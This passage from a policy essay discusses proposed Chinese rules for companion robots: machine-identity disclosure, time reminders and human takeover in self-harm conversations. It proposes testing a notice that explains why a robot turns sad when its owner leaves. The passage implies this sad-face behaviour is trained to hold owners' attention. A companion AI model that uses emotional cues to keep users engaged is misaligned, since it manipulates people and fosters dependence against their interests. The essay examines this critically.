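Most of these rules require makers to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. 段 and colleagues claim that people who clearly know this are much less likely to become emotionally dependent, but they cite no evidence. The experiments with NAO and with warm language models give this claim little support. People who own a companion robot already know it is a machine, so they don't need a notice.

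Reminders that a robot is a machine can help a visitor who briefly mistakes a silicone-skinned robot for a human, particularly as the faces improve, or a child who may need to hear it more than once. Reminders about time are more informative, because people can easily lose track of how long they have been talking. But the reminders come at fixed intervals, while the sad face appears when the owner has decided to leave. A reminder at that moment would be more relevant, for example a message on the owner's phone that the robot had detected a departure and changed its expression.

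An intervention can also do harm. The draft Measures required a human to take over a conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law cited by Singer and Sheehan, objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. A constant reminder on a robot would be much milder, but a voice repeating "I am a robot" would be hard to live with, and most owners would soon stop noticing a reminder light.

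No rule in force explicitly requires a notice like the one in the disclosed version of the goodbye, which tells owners why the robot looks sad. Research on companion apps' farewells gives some reason to think such a notice would help. The drafters of China's standard could test this before settling on a constant reminder, by having UBTECH give some owners the identity reminder and others a notice about what the training rewards, then comparing how long each group stays after saying goodbye.
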